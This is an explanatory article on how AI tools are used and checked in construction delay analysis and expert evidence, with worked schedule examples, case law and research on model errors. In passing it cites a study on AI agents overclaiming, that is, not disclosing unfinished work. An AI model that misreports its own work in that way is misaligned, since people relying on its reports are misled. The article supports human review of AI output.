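# Human oversight of AI findings in construction delay claims and expert evidence

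## How construction delay claims are analysed and where AI is used

A construction delay claim is a demand for more time, more money or both, which a party to a building contract makes when the project runs late. Delay analysis is the retrospective study of what delayed the project, by how much and who was responsible. In a dispute, a delay expert does this analysis from the project's source records: its schedules and the diaries, minutes, letters and photographs that people produced during the work. The expert then gives an opinion to a tribunal, which here means a judge, arbitrator, adjudicator or dispute board.

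Artificial intelligence (AI) is used in delay claims largely to work with documents. Software can now sort them, extract dates and draft passages of the expert's report. Human oversight means that a competent person checks those results against the records before a tribunal relies on them. The checks needed depend on how the analysis works and what the parties dispute.

### Time and money

The employer (the client who orders the work) and the contractor agree on a completion date. They usually also agree on liquidated damages, a fixed sum that the contractor pays for each day of late completion that it is responsible for. If an event at the employer's risk holds up the work, the contractor can ask for an extension of time (a later completion date). A contractor who finishes 30 days late, and proves that the employer was responsible for 20 of those days, pays liquidated damages for only 10.

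An extension also benefits the employer. According to the Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a British guide to these disputes, it sets a new completion date and stops time from becoming "at large". When time is at large, the contractor only has to finish within a reasonable time, and there is no date from which liquidated damages can run.

Delay also costs the contractor money, because site staff, cranes and offices stay longer than it priced for. Recovering those costs is a separate question from getting more time. Under the common contracts, for example, bad weather can entitle the contractor to an extension but no payment. Where the employer owes payment, the Society of Construction Law ties it to the costs the contractor actually incurred when the event took effect, not those in the extra weeks at the end of the job, so the amount depends on when the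 delay happened as well as how long it lasted.

### Critical path and float

A schedule, or programme in British usage, is a dated plan of a project's activities that shows how they are linked. The first agreed version is the baseline, and later updates record progress. The dates follow from the links, as a small invented project shows. Its builders put up a steel-framed building while a factory makes the switchgear, the equipment that controls the electrical supply.

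| Activity | Path | Days | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excavation | A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Foundations | A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Steel | A | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Cladding | A | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Approval of switchgear drawings | B | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Switchgear fabrication and delivery | B | 50 | 15 | 65 | 15 |
| Commissioning | A and B | 10 | 80 | 90 | 0 |

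Commissioning takes ten days and cannot start until both paths are complete. Path A takes 80 days and path B takes 65, so planned completion is day 90. Path A with commissioning is the critical path, the chain of linked activities that fixes the completion date. Each day lost on it delays the project by a day. Path B has 15 days of float, the time an activity can slip before it delays completion. If the drawings are approved ten days late, the project still finishes on day 90. If they are approved 20 days late, the switchgear arrives on day 85 and the project finishes on day 95.

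Float changes as the job goes on. Losing five days in the excavation pushes completion to day 95 and raises the float on the switchgear from 15 days to 20. The two activities on path B also share their float, which can lead to results that contractors find hard to accept. If the employer's engineer approves the drawings on day 30, using up all 15 days, and the contractor's factory then takes 55 days instead of 50, the project finishes five days late. Under many contracts the contractor pays for those five days, although its own slip would have done no harm if the engineer had been on time. The Society of Construction Law accepts this outcome where the contract has no clear term on float. In its view, neither side owns the float, and an extension is due only once the employer's delay reaches the critical path.

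Concurrent delay is harder still to analyse. It occurs when different parties are responsible for overlapping delays, each able to delay completion. In the Society's example, a contractor's own problem will push completion from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks later the employer orders a change that, taken alone, would have delayed completion from 1 to 14 February. On one view, both are causes of delay in those two weeks, and the contractor gets an extension for them. On the other, the project was going to be late anyway, so the employer's change caused no delay and the contractor owes liquidated damages for all five weeks. Schedule data cannot settle whether the contractor owes damages for the two disputed weeks, because the choice between these views is a legal one. The Society prefers the second view, in line with what were then recent decisions of lower English courts, but warns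 that an appeal court might disagree.

### Three ways to measure the delay

An as-planned against as-built analysis compares the baseline dates with the actual dates. In the sample project, suppose the steel finished on day 72 instead of day 60, the cladding then took its planned 20 days, and commissioning ended on day 102. The comparison shows that the 12 days were lost in the steelwork, and the analyst goes to the records to find out why. Because the method needs only a baseline and reliable actual dates, analysts use it when the schedule updates are few or doubtful. However, software does little of the reasoning. The analyst decides from the facts which activities were critical, and the Society asks the analyst to set out the reasons. The Society's version of the method divides the job into periods and makes the comparison in each.

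Time slice analysis, the Society's name for one form of windows analysis, also divides the project into periods, typically of a month, but relies on a series of updated schedules. The analyst checks that each update records progress correctly and that its plan for the remaining work is realistic, then identifies the critical path at that date and the days lost since the previous update. The analyst looks for causes only after these steps. The advantage of this method is that it follows the critical path when it moves. In the sample project, if the drawings are still unapproved on day 30 and path A is on time, path B has no float left. Each further day of waiting then delays completion, but an analyst who looked only at the planned critical path would be examining the wrong trade's work.

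Time impact analysis works in the opposite direction, from a cause to its likely effect. The analyst takes the schedule as it stood when an event occurred, inserts a small chain of activities that represents the event (a "fragnet"), and recalculates the schedule in software. If the engineer rejects the switchgear drawings on day 15 and a new round of approval takes 20 days, the predicted completion moves from day 90 to day 95. Because this result is a forecast, it still shows a five-day delay even if the factory then works overtime, delivers by day 80, and the project loses no time.

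For that reason the Society recommends time impact analysis while the work is under way, when a decision on an extension can't wait for the actual outcome. In 2017 it dropped its earlier preference for the method in disputes after completion. It now notes that methods which start from the actual delay are generally thought more reliable, because they take in every possible cause and not only the events an analyst chose to model. *Junk science*, an International Bar Association article on the retrospective use of time impact analysis, is blunter and calls the term itself "maddeningly vague". A contractor's expert and an employer's expert can therefore reach different figures from the same files without either making a mistake. The Society expects such differences when one assessment is prospective and the other retrospective.

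### The guidance behind the methods

The Protocol describes six methods in common use, including these three. It has no legal force of its own and the contract overrides it, but people consult it widely. The Society of Construction Law counted more than 38,500 downloads between 2005 and April 2018. The factors it lists for choosing a method include the contract terms, the value of the dispute and the quality of the records. The conclusion has to be sound as a matter of common sense, whichever method the analyst uses.

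American practice has two documents of its own. *Forensic Schedule Analysis* (Hoshino, Livengood and Carson, 2011) is a revision of Recommended Practice 29R-03 of AACE International, a professional body for cost and schedule specialists. AACE International presents it as a technical reference that discusses methods whether or not courts have accepted them. According to *Delay Analysis on Non-CPM Scheduled Projects* (Zack and Collins, 2012), it sets out detailed protocols for nine methods. The same paper points out that a substantial share of projects never had a critical path schedule to analyse.

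The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) published *Schedule Delay Analysis*, Standard 67-17, in 2017. It contains 35 guidelines for using critical path schedules to divide responsibility for delay. *Help Available To Evaluate the Impact of Construction Delays*, an article in the trade magazine ENR, highlights the guideline that a delay should be the sole cause of lateness before anyone receives compensation for it.

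These documents give analysts little guidance on AI. According to *AI in Forensic Schedule Analysis*, Hall's article for fellow practitioners, AACE International acknowledged in 2024 that it had no recommended practice for machine learning, although commercial products were already on sale.

### Three kinds of software

Scheduling software, such as the widely used Primavera P6, calculates by fixed rules. Each activity starts when the last of its predecessors finishes and ends after its duration. With the same file and settings, the program gives day 90 for the sample project every time. Errors in its results come from what people enter. If someone deletes the link between delivery and commissioning, the program will still show day 90 however late the switchgear arrives. The Society also advises caution with float values where a schedule mixes several working calendars, such as a five-day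 week on site and a seven-day week at the factory.

A document classifier sorts documents by giving them labels such as "site diary", "letter about drawings" or "notice of delay". Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled. It does not calculate dates or write text. Its typical error is to mislabel a document, for example by labelling a letter that mentions "panel approval" as cladding correspondence when the letter is about electrical panels.

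Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Copilot, are trained on text and produce answers by predicting likely words. They are far more flexible than classifiers, since one model can summarise a letter, list the dates in a set of minutes and draft a paragraph about both. Predicting likely words can also produce a hallucination, a statement of fact about something that does not exist or is not in the source. Hall warns of output that cites activities, dates, links and float values that are not in the schedule, in prose that reads like real analysis. A model may also give different answers to the same question on different runs, which is awkward in delay claims because the opposing expert will try to repeat the work.

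Commercial products often combine these tools. A language model can pass a schedule to a calculating program, or write one itself, and then report the result. The arithmetic may then be as dependable as that of P6, but the model still determined which file was used and what was calculated. A tribunal would need to know which steps the model performed and which the program performed, and an expert who says only that "AI" found the critical path leaves this out.

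### From the documents to the witness box

Delay analysis begins with gathering and reading the project's records. *The use of AI tools for expert work* (Patmore, 2024), by a delay expert at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, gives this as the first step. The reading can take up much of an analyst's time. Classifiers sort the files by type and subject, and language models summarise long ones. The firm's article *Risk and Reward* (2024) describes trial and error as necessary in each case before the output is fit to use, so a tool that worked on one project's files is likely to need adjusting for the next.

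The analyst uses the sorted documents to build a chronology, a dated list of events. Language models can extract the events and draft the entries. In the sample project, the date the drawings were approved would enter the analysis at this step, perhaps from a stamp or from a letter that mentions the stamp.

The analyst then identifies the agreed baseline schedule, which may mean choosing among several files with similar names, and puts the updates in order. Software can read the files, compare successive updates and flag activities that overran. Hall estimates that tracing the critical path by hand through a schedule with 3,000 activities and 14 monthly updates could take 40 hours or more, and that AI could cut the assembly of the data to a fraction of that. These figures are a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement, but the scale of the task is plausible.

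The analyst then chooses the periods to study, measures the critical delay in each and looks for its causes. A tool can match site diaries against the critical activities of a given month and put the relevant entries side by side. Deciding whether the steel was late because of the crane, the design or the weather, and which party bears that risk, requires judgement about evidence and contract terms. Hall leaves causation and concurrent delay to the expert, even where software has assembled everything the expert reads. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so a misfiled letter can lead to a wrong finding about responsibility.

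Analysts use language models again when writing the report. The models can draft a factual account of one delay event from a chosen set of records, or check that terms stay consistent through a long text. When testifying, the expert answers questions without a model's help, often from an advocate who has spent weeks looking for a poorly supported date.

### How many experts use AI

AI tools can do these tasks, but it is less certain how often delay experts use them to do so. The most direct figures on expert witnesses come from the *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025), which Bond Solon, a British training company, ran in September 2025. Of 525 experts, 106 (20 per cent) had used AI as expert witnesses, up from 9.31 per cent a year earlier. Most used it for research, for rewording and proofreading, or for calculations. A few used it for something closer to delay work, such as preparing a chronology.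 One, short of time, had tried AI on documents that were delivered late, and was not convinced that experts should use it at all.

The sample is weak evidence about construction, however, because 71 per cent of the respondents worked in medicine or healthcare and only 15 gave surveying or building as their field. Yet Hilborne (2026) reports in *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* that construction and building experts are the country's second-largest group of expert witnesses, after medical practitioners. The rate among delay experts could be well above 20 per cent or below it.

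AI use is more common among the lawyers and arbitrators they work with. The *2025 International Arbitration Survey* by Queen Mary University of London and White & Case (2025) found that reliance on AI was growing and was expected to grow rapidly. Of its 2,402 respondents, 64 per cent had used AI for fact-finding and legal research in the past five years, and 91 per cent expected to use it to investigate facts and review documents in the next five, according to The Asia Business Daily's *91% of Arbitration Practitioners Plan to Use AI*. Those figures cover all kinds of arbitration, and the 64 per cent includes anyone who had tried AI for these tasks in that period. The consultancy Secretariat (2026) surveyed legal professionals and described adoption in expert discovery as still "nascent", but expected it to become mainstream within a year.

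### What the expert owes the tribunal

A party pays the delay expert, but the expert's duty is to the tribunal. In England, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules puts that duty above any obligation to the client. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from January 2026, also addresses the independent witness and distinguishes this role from that of the advisory expert, whom a party may hire simply to help its case. An independent expert has to report the records that hurt the client's case as well as those that help it, including when software selected the records.

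The opinion must also be the expert's own. James McCreath, a barrister, told a conference of expert witnesses in November 2025 that they could use AI for a first draft of complex factual material, provided they checked the detail. "Because you are the expert, the court cares about what you think," he said, according to RICS, the professional body for surveyors. At the same conference, Mr Justice Waksman, who heads the specialist construction court in London, said a solicitor who had insisted on supplying an expert with an AI-written draft report had committed "a gross breach of duty", the Law Society Gazette reported. In the Bond Solon survey, 14 per cent of experts said they would accept such an instruction.

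Finally, the expert has to explain how they found the critical path in each period, why they chose one baseline over another, and what evidence ties an event to its cause. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, would also require experts to declare their use of AI, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Hall argues that however much the tools improve, a named person who can defend the conclusions will still be needed, because that need comes from how disputes are decided and not from AI's current faults. If opposing counsel asks why the approval date is day 15 and not day 30, an expert who answers only that the software extracted it gives the tribunal no way to tell whether the date is right.

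## How one unchecked error can change who is held responsible

Reading a date from a letter is one of the simplest tasks in a delay analysis, but a large sum can depend on the date. In the sample project, approval of the switchgear drawings was due on day 15, and path B had 15 days of float.

Suppose that on day 30 the employer's engineer approves the drawings on condition that the electricity company accepts the cable route, and gives final approval on day 40. The factory cannot start before then, and under the contract the employer bears the risk of late approvals. Fabrication and delivery take the planned 50 days, so path B ends on day 90. The contractor's steelwork takes eight days too long, so path A ends on day 88. Commissioning has to wait for the switchgear, so path B determines the completion date, and the project finishes on day 100, ten days late.

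An analyst now asks a language model for the approval date. The model gives day 30, from the conditional letter, and nobody opens the letter to check. Path B then appears to end on day 80, using up its float but not delaying completion. Path A governs, and the contractor's steelwork looks like the only cause of delay. Liquidated damages of $20,000 a day run until actual completion, so the contractor owes $200,000. With the right date, the contractor would get a ten-day extension under this example's rule on overlapping delay and owe nothing.

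The analyst can catch the mistake by comparing the predicted completion date with the actual one. The wrong model predicts completion on day 98, but the project finished on day 100. The model doesn't explain the other two days, so the analyst should recheck the letters.

The comparison fails if the analyst also enters the actual delivery date, day 90, from the delivery note. With approval on day 30, the factory seems to have taken 60 days instead of 50, and the contractor is held responsible for the extra 10 days. The model now gives the correct completion date but attributes this part of the delay to the wrong party.

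| | Correct approval date | Misread date, planned factory time | Misread date, actual delivery date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final approval | Day 40 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Fabrication and delivery | 50 days | 50 days | 60 days |
| Path B ends | Day 90 | Day 80 | Day 90 |
| Path A ends | Day 88 | Day 88 | Day 88 |
| Completion in the model | Day 100 | Day 98 | Day 100 |
| Apparent main cause | Engineer's approval | Contractor's steelwork | Contractor's factory |

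To find the error in the last column, someone has to read the two letters, or factory records showing that work began on day 40. They also need the contract, because some contracts let a factory start on a conditional approval, in which case day 30 would be the right date.

### Who pays for the overlapping days

Path A was eight days late and path B was ten days late. Either delay alone would have held up commissioning for the first eight days, and the employer alone is responsible for the last two. Jurisdictions and contracts differ in how they treat the first eight days.

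English law on concurrent delay is unsettled, according to *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in England*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The Court of Appeal has endorsed a definition that requires causes of "approximately equal causative potency". HKA's *Concurrent delay in construction* criticises this definition as narrow and unhelpful. FTI Consulting's *Concurrency & Competing Causes* explains that cases following the Malmaison decision allow the contractor an extension of time for the overlap, and the employer cannot claim liquidated damages for that period.

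Under the competing line, a later event that adds nothing to the delay does not count. The contractor would therefore get the same ten days here, provided the steelwork slipped after day 40, because by then the late approval had already pushed completion to day 100.

Scottish courts can apportion concurrent delay between the parties. In *City Inn v Shepherd* (2007), the judge held that this may be right, and pointed to a 1957 decision of an American contract appeals board that did the same. The ruling rested on a contract that called for a "fair and reasonable" extension, and English courts have rejected the approach, according to CMS's *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in Scotland*. The parties can also agree in the contract who bears the risk. In *North Midland v Cyden* (2018), the Court of Appeal enforced a clause that put the risk of concurrent delay on the contractor.

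| Rule for the eight days | Extension | Damages owed with the correct date | Added by the misread date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmaison | 10 days | $0 | $200,000 |
| Apportionment, if the court splits them equally | 6 days | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Clause putting concurrent delay on the contractor | 2 days | $160,000 | $40,000 |

This example uses the Malmaison rule. The misread date costs the contractor money under all three rules, because path B no longer looks late and the analysis shows no overlap. A lawyer who receives that analysis has no reason to raise concurrent delay. The contractor also loses a claim for its site costs over the last two days. CMS notes that contractors generally cannot recover such costs for the concurrent period itself.

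### Errors in a chain of work

Hall argues that errors like this are a particular danger in delay analysis because each stage feeds the next. Once an early error reaches the expert's opinion, nobody may be able to trace it without an audit trail, a record linking each finding to its source and to the person who checked it. Hall concludes that the amount of checking should depend on how later stages use the result, as well as on how hard the task looks. The approval date is a good example because it takes seconds to extract, but every later step relies on it.

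Hall describes eight stages before the expert testifies, beginning with sorting the documents and building the chronology and ending with writing the report. Hall gives no error rates.

If each of the eight stages is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all eight are right in about 85 per cent of analyses (0.98⁸), so roughly one analysis in seven contains an error. If a check at every stage catches four errors in five, the error rate per stage falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and all eight stages are right in about 97 per cent of analyses (0.996⁸). These rates are assumptions, and many errors would be harmless. For example, a wrong date for an activity with plenty of float may not change the conclusion.

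A single check at the end would also give about 97 per cent if it caught four in five of the faulty analyses, but 91 per cent if it caught only two in five. Checking earlier helps because the errors are easier to see. At the second stage, the checker compares one date with one letter, whereas by the eighth that date is one detail in a finished argument about the steelwork.

### Why the errors are not independent

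*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) does a similar calculation for ten items at 90 per cent each and gets about 35 per cent. It warns that language models do not meet the assumption of independence, since one early misreading can make everything that depends on it fail. It adds that the true figure could be higher or lower than the simple product.

If each of the eight stages is wrong in 2 per cent of projects, the share of analyses free of error ranges from 84 per cent, when no two errors fall in the same project, to 98 per cent, when the errors all fall in the same projects, perhaps because a few have terrible scans. Dependence between errors can therefore hardly lower the 85 per cent expected from independent errors, as long as each stage's error rate stays at 2 per cent. A bigger worry is that a stage that was right 98 per cent of the time when tested alone may do worse inside a chain.

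Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of this kind in *The Decomposition Tax*. They split mathematics problems into stages and gave them to 21 fairly small language models. In some runs every stage received the original problem, and in others each later stage received only the previous stage's output. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 55.5 per cent to 15 per cent when the later stages did not receive the original problem. Much of the loss occurred because stages listed the quantities but left out how they were related. A chronology that records a conditional approval as "drawings approved, day 30" similarly leaves out the condition.

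Delay work involves different tasks and often much larger models, so the size of that loss is a poor guide to what would happen there. The remedy is more likely to apply. When only one stage could be shown the problem again, choosing the stage after the loss worked better than choosing the stage before it, on all seven models in that test. For a delay analyst, that means having the letter open when checking the critical path, and not only the chronology.

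Mistakes can also accumulate within one long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. The Qwen3 "thinking" models in its tests, which reason before they answer, did not have this problem.

Dependence matters most between the tool and its checks. The 97 per cent figure assumes that the checks catch four in five of the tool's errors, but a second language model used as a check might read the conditional letter the same way as the first. If the checks caught only one error in five, the chain would be free of error about 88 per cent of the time, which is barely better than with no checks.

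Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false statements that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false statements and another accepts 5 per cent, both accept the same false statement in 0.5 per cent of cases when their errors are independent. If the better model makes only errors that the other also makes, this rises to 5 per cent, ten times as high. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors, about the level measured between models' text answers, gives 2.1 per cent.

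Using a checker from a different developer may not help much. In tests that read the models' internal signals, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the signals, shared errors rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) reports that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. None of these tests used project letters, but they give little reason to treat agreement between two models as proof of a date. A person who reads the letter itself, not just the tool's summary of it, provides a more independent check.

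### Answers that vary between runs

Hall also objects that an expert may be unable to reproduce a model's answer when challenged. Answers vary partly by design, because a language model normally picks each word with some randomness. Users of many models can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the answers can still differ. One reason is that servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic.

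Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 hard legal questions to three models, 20 times each, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 changed its answer about which party should win at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 did so on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound reasoning in them. The models had weighed the arguments differently, which could also happen when a model decides whether a crane or a design change delayed the steel.

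Those models are now old, and newer ones seem more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether AI agents had disclosed unfinished work in each of 774 cases. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1 per cent of them. However, the model was choosing between a few labels, and long extractions leave more room for variation.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, ran DeepSeek V3, a low-cost model, twice on 50 Italian tax judgments at temperature zero. On a standard measure of overlap, the two runs scored 78.3 per cent for legal issues and 73.2 per cent for citations. Two human experts who read 20 of the judgments scored 88.1 per cent for issues and 97.1 per cent for citations. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model because it included invented citations that a later filter would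 have removed.

Engineers can make a model's output fully repeatable, but *CoRun* (2026) reports that existing methods can cut the amount of work a server handles by up to 74 per cent, and proposes a method with a smaller loss. *LLM-42* (2026) describes repeatable running as largely confined to debugging and verification. Repeatable output can still be wrong. In a test on contracts in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), one model gave a stable answer on 24 of 30 items, and three of those answers were wrong every time.

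Hall's objection is therefore strongest when a conclusion rests on the model's output alone. If the expert has kept the output and checked the approval date against the letter, the opposing expert can check the same letter without running the model again.

### Human errors and fixed-rule software

One reply to Hall is that human analysts make mistakes too, and the case law has good examples. In *City Inn*, the employer's expert used scheduling software to build a critical path model of the finished hotel. According to the model, none of the events the contractor relied on had caused delay. Under cross-examination, the expert accepted that several links between activities were wrong. One left out a floor of the building, and some activities the model showed as non-critical were critical. The judge found that any significant error in the input was liable to invalidate the entire analysis, and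 generally preferred the contractor's expert, who had worked without such a model. A later article in Building, a trade magazine, cautions against reading this as a rejection of the software, because the contractor's original linked schedule was missing.

*Skanska v Egger* is closer to the unchecked letter. The solicitor Dominic Helps writes in Building that one side's expert let a team of assistants select the data and did not check their work. The expert was not entirely familiar with the report, and the judge was unimpressed. Helps adds that experts often reach "alarmingly different answers" from the same facts. Fenwick Elliott's *Thomas Barnes & Sons Plc v Blackburn with Darwen Borough Council* describes another case, in which the judge agreed with criticism that a delay expert had over-simplified the analysis and failed to investigate every potential cause.

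These cases weaken any argument that assumes human analysts are faultless, but checking is still just as necessary. The lack of it was part of the problem in *Skanska*. Hall compares AI with a junior analyst whose work a senior must review. However, a junior can explain why they chose day 30, while the explanation a model gives when asked may be no more reliable than the date.

The other reply, which is largely right, is that fixed-rule software can do the calculations. In *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025), strong language models were nearly perfect on scheduling problems with simple links between activities but failed badly once downtime, time windows and clashes between tasks interacted. Models have improved a great deal since then, but there is still little reason to have one predict an answer that scheduling software can calculate.

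Simple rules can also catch some of the invented activities, dates and float values that Hall warns about. A program can look up each activity number in the schedule file and reject any that are not there. Piccioli and colleagues used a similar filter on legal citations. It searched the judgment for each citation and cut the share of invented ones from 11.7 to 0.9 per cent, but also removed seven valid ones out of 233. Such a filter would still pass the misread approval, because the letter exists and day 30 is its real date. Scheduling software would also accept the date and calculate the wrong critical path from it.

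### Correct calculations that contradict events

Even with the right dates, a sound calculation can give a result that does not match what happened. This is delay consultant Mark Sanders's main complaint in his International Bar Association article about time impact analysis. He accepts the method as a forecast but argues that using it after the project is finished is like using a model to work out yesterday's weather.

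Suppose the engineer again gives final approval on day 40, but the factory works overtime and delivers on day 75. The steelwork still runs eight days over, so path A ends on day 88 and the project finishes on day 98. An analyst who inserts the late approval into the original schedule gets a completion date of day 100 and attributes ten days of delay to the engineer. The software's calculation is correct, but the project was only eight days late, and the steelwork caused the whole delay.

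Sanders also doubts that ten analysts, working separately on a complex project, would model the same events with the same links and durations. He notes that in *Costain v Haswell* (2009) the court criticised each side's expert for analysing the events that helped their own client. A language model that drafted the inserted activities would also be choosing events, links and durations, and the scheduling software would calculate the effect of whatever it chose.

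Sanders thinks that ten analysts given the same data would reach the same result if they used methods that start from actual progress. But if that data included the misread approval and the actual delivery date, all ten could blame the factory.

Practice has moved closer to what Sanders recommends, though not completely. He cites a review of large disputes from 2010 to 2021 in which analysts compared planned with actual dates in 52 per cent of cases and used time impact analysis in 7 per cent. But at a 2023 presentation on time impact analysis, 55 per cent of the 545 people polled said they used it retrospectively.

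Judges also disagree about whether to assess extensions of time by looking forward or back. CMS notes that the judge in *Fluor v Shanghai Zhenhua* (2018) suggested in passing that looking forward was right, while judges in other cases have favoured looking back. Under the forward-looking approach, the contractor in the overtime example could get ten days for the late approval, even though the switchgear arrived 13 days before the cladding was finished. The tribunal can make an informed choice between the two approaches only if the expert reports the actual delivery date alongside the forecast.

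## Why the source records must be complete and even-handed

An expert can report an actual delivery date only if somebody kept the delivery note and the analyst has a copy. A person can catch an AI tool's misreading of a letter by opening the letter, but checking the tool's output against the file won't reveal a letter that was missing from the file. Researchers have studied how often delay files have such gaps by observing and surveying analysts and by rereading the papers of finished disputes.

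### A study of how analysts work

Boyacioglu, Greenwood and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Forensic Analysis of Construction Project Delays Through Digital Interventions*, set out to describe the usual process of delay analysis and improve it with software. They searched four databases and narrowed 2,797 results to 276 relevant publications. Over three years they also observed, at intervals, a company that manages construction claims, and used its archive. From this they built a three-stage model of retrieving information, analysing it and presenting the evidence. They sent a questionnaire to 50 selected specialists and received 30 valid replies. Of these 30 specialists, 28 recognised the model as the process they knew, though probably few would have disagreed with stages that broad.

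In follow-up interviews, 11 of the respondents, eight of them delay analysts, rated seven sources of information by how much they wanted them and how easily they could get them. Schedules and contract documents scored well on both. Progress records were desirable but often unavailable, while correspondence was only moderately desirable but reasonably available. A tool that reads whatever it is given will therefore tend to receive many letters in which the parties argue about progress, and fewer of the diaries and reports that recorded it.

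The team then built a prototype called FIMViz, which links project records to a three-dimensional model of the building. A user can click on a piece of steelwork and open the documents about its delay. The AI component is used earlier, to sort the disorganised folder that the client sends. A program lists every file with its name and folder path. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, picks keywords from them, and a standard grouping method called k-means puts files with similar keywords together. The program then copies or moves the files into new folders. The researchers also used text recognition and image labelling, but the keywords came largely from names and paths, so the model has little information about a letter saved as "scan0047.pdf".

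Five of the 11 interviewees thought FIMViz "mostly" improved the existing process, and six thought it "somewhat" did. Two saw it as useful only for presentation, and others worried about the cost, the users' technical skill and arbitrators who dislike technology. The interviewees had watched a short video that did not explicitly show the AI component, and Boyacioglu and colleagues acknowledge that they never evaluated that component. The researchers also do not report how many documents were misfiled or how much time was saved, so their statement that AI can significantly improve efficiency is a reasonable but untested expectation. The work came from a doctoral studentship arranged with the consultancy Project Advisors International, where one of the four researchers works.

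### How much of the effort goes into records

Boyacioglu and colleagues report that retrieving information takes about 70 per cent of the analyst's effort. They credit the estimate to Alkass and colleagues in one place and to a 2020 paper by Ali and colleagues in another. Alkass, Tribaldos and colleagues (1995), the older source, introduced a computer system for delay claims in *Computer aided construction delay analysis and claims preparation* and tried it on one building project. Atanasov, Greenwood and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic delay analysis as evidence of transaction costs in construction projects*, also trace the figure to Alkass's team and point out that it had no empirical support.

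Boyacioglu and colleagues also cite a 2020 conference paper by Atanasov and two co-authors for a review of twelve delay analyses in which records work took up to 90 per cent of the time in some instances. The 2022 paper reports the same figure, again for twelve analyses, and gives the hours. All twelve came from one consultancy's timesheets.

| Work | Hours | Share of classified hours |
|---|---|---|
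| Preliminary tasks | 764 | 7% |
| Measuring the delay | 7,941 | 69% |
| Analysing its causes | 2,765 | 24% |
| Impossible to classify | 5,984 | – |

Measuring the delay took 90 per cent or more of the classified hours in three of the analyses and less than 45 per cent in three others. This category includes comparing planned with actual dates, drawing charts and drafting the findings, as well as finding and checking records. The category for causes also includes reading records and building chronologies. About a third of all the hours fit neither category. The 69 per cent figure is therefore close to the old estimate of 70 partly by luck, because the two figures measure different things.

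Records work probably takes most of the time in many cases, but that doesn't mean AI could remove most of the cost. According to Atanasov and colleagues, most of those hours went on validating the actual dates, which an analyst still has to do after using AI to extract them.

### What experts found wrong with the files

*Forensic delay analysis* (Atanasov, Greenwood and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same lead author, looks at why experts disagree. It examines the reports and decisions in twelve disputes in Britain and overseas, and lists the problems that the experts or decision makers raised.

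| Problem with the records | Disputes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Experts disagreed on the baseline or used different ones | 8 |
| Schedule updates misstated the progress of the work | 8 |
| One side disputed the accuracy of the records | 8 |
| Electronic version of the updates unavailable | 7 |
| Irregular schedule updates | 5 |
| Several records gave conflicting actual dates | 5 |
| Records unavailable to one of the parties | 3 |

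In all twelve disputes, at least one party had the baseline and the records of actual progress, although these were sometimes incomplete. The researchers concluded that the main problems were who disclosed the records and how the experts interpreted them. All the cases came from one organisation's archive and had become formal disputes, so the counts may overstate how poor the records are on ordinary projects. A follow-up extended the work to 20 disputes and 33 reasons for disagreement. Atanasov, Greenwood and colleagues (2022), in *Corrigendum to: Factual disagreements in construction delay disputes*, report that 50 of the 404 analysts they invited rated the reasons. The respondents considered all 33 important, so the ratings give little help in deciding which to tackle first.

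The records also limit which method an analyst can use. Time slice analysis requires regular updates, and Boyacioglu and colleagues note that even the baseline and the record of actual progress are sometimes incomplete. In one of the twelve disputes, over a shopping centre, the claimant modified the method that the contract required because schedules and records were unavailable, and that was why the parties went to a formal dispute. An AI tool can accidentally create the same difficulty if, for example, it files four of the monthly updates under "progress reports". The analyst may then believe that they don't exist and choose a weaker method.

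### How a file misleads a tool

A missing update hides any movement of the critical path between the updates on either side of it. Suppose the sample project's file has updates for days 15 and 60 but none between them. The late switchgear is critical by day 60, but the schedules don't show whether it became critical on day 31 or day 59. A language model asked for a month-by-month account may fill the gap with a coherent account that the schedules don't support.

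A PDF print of a schedule shows bars and dates but often leaves out the links between activities, which are in the native file that the scheduling software saves. Without them, nobody can recalculate the schedule. An AI model can still guess a critical path from the dates, and the guess will look much like a calculated answer. In a dispute over a teaching facility, the defendant argued that no robust assessment was possible without the electronic version. Its expert, who also lacked many of the site records, could only criticise the other side's report.

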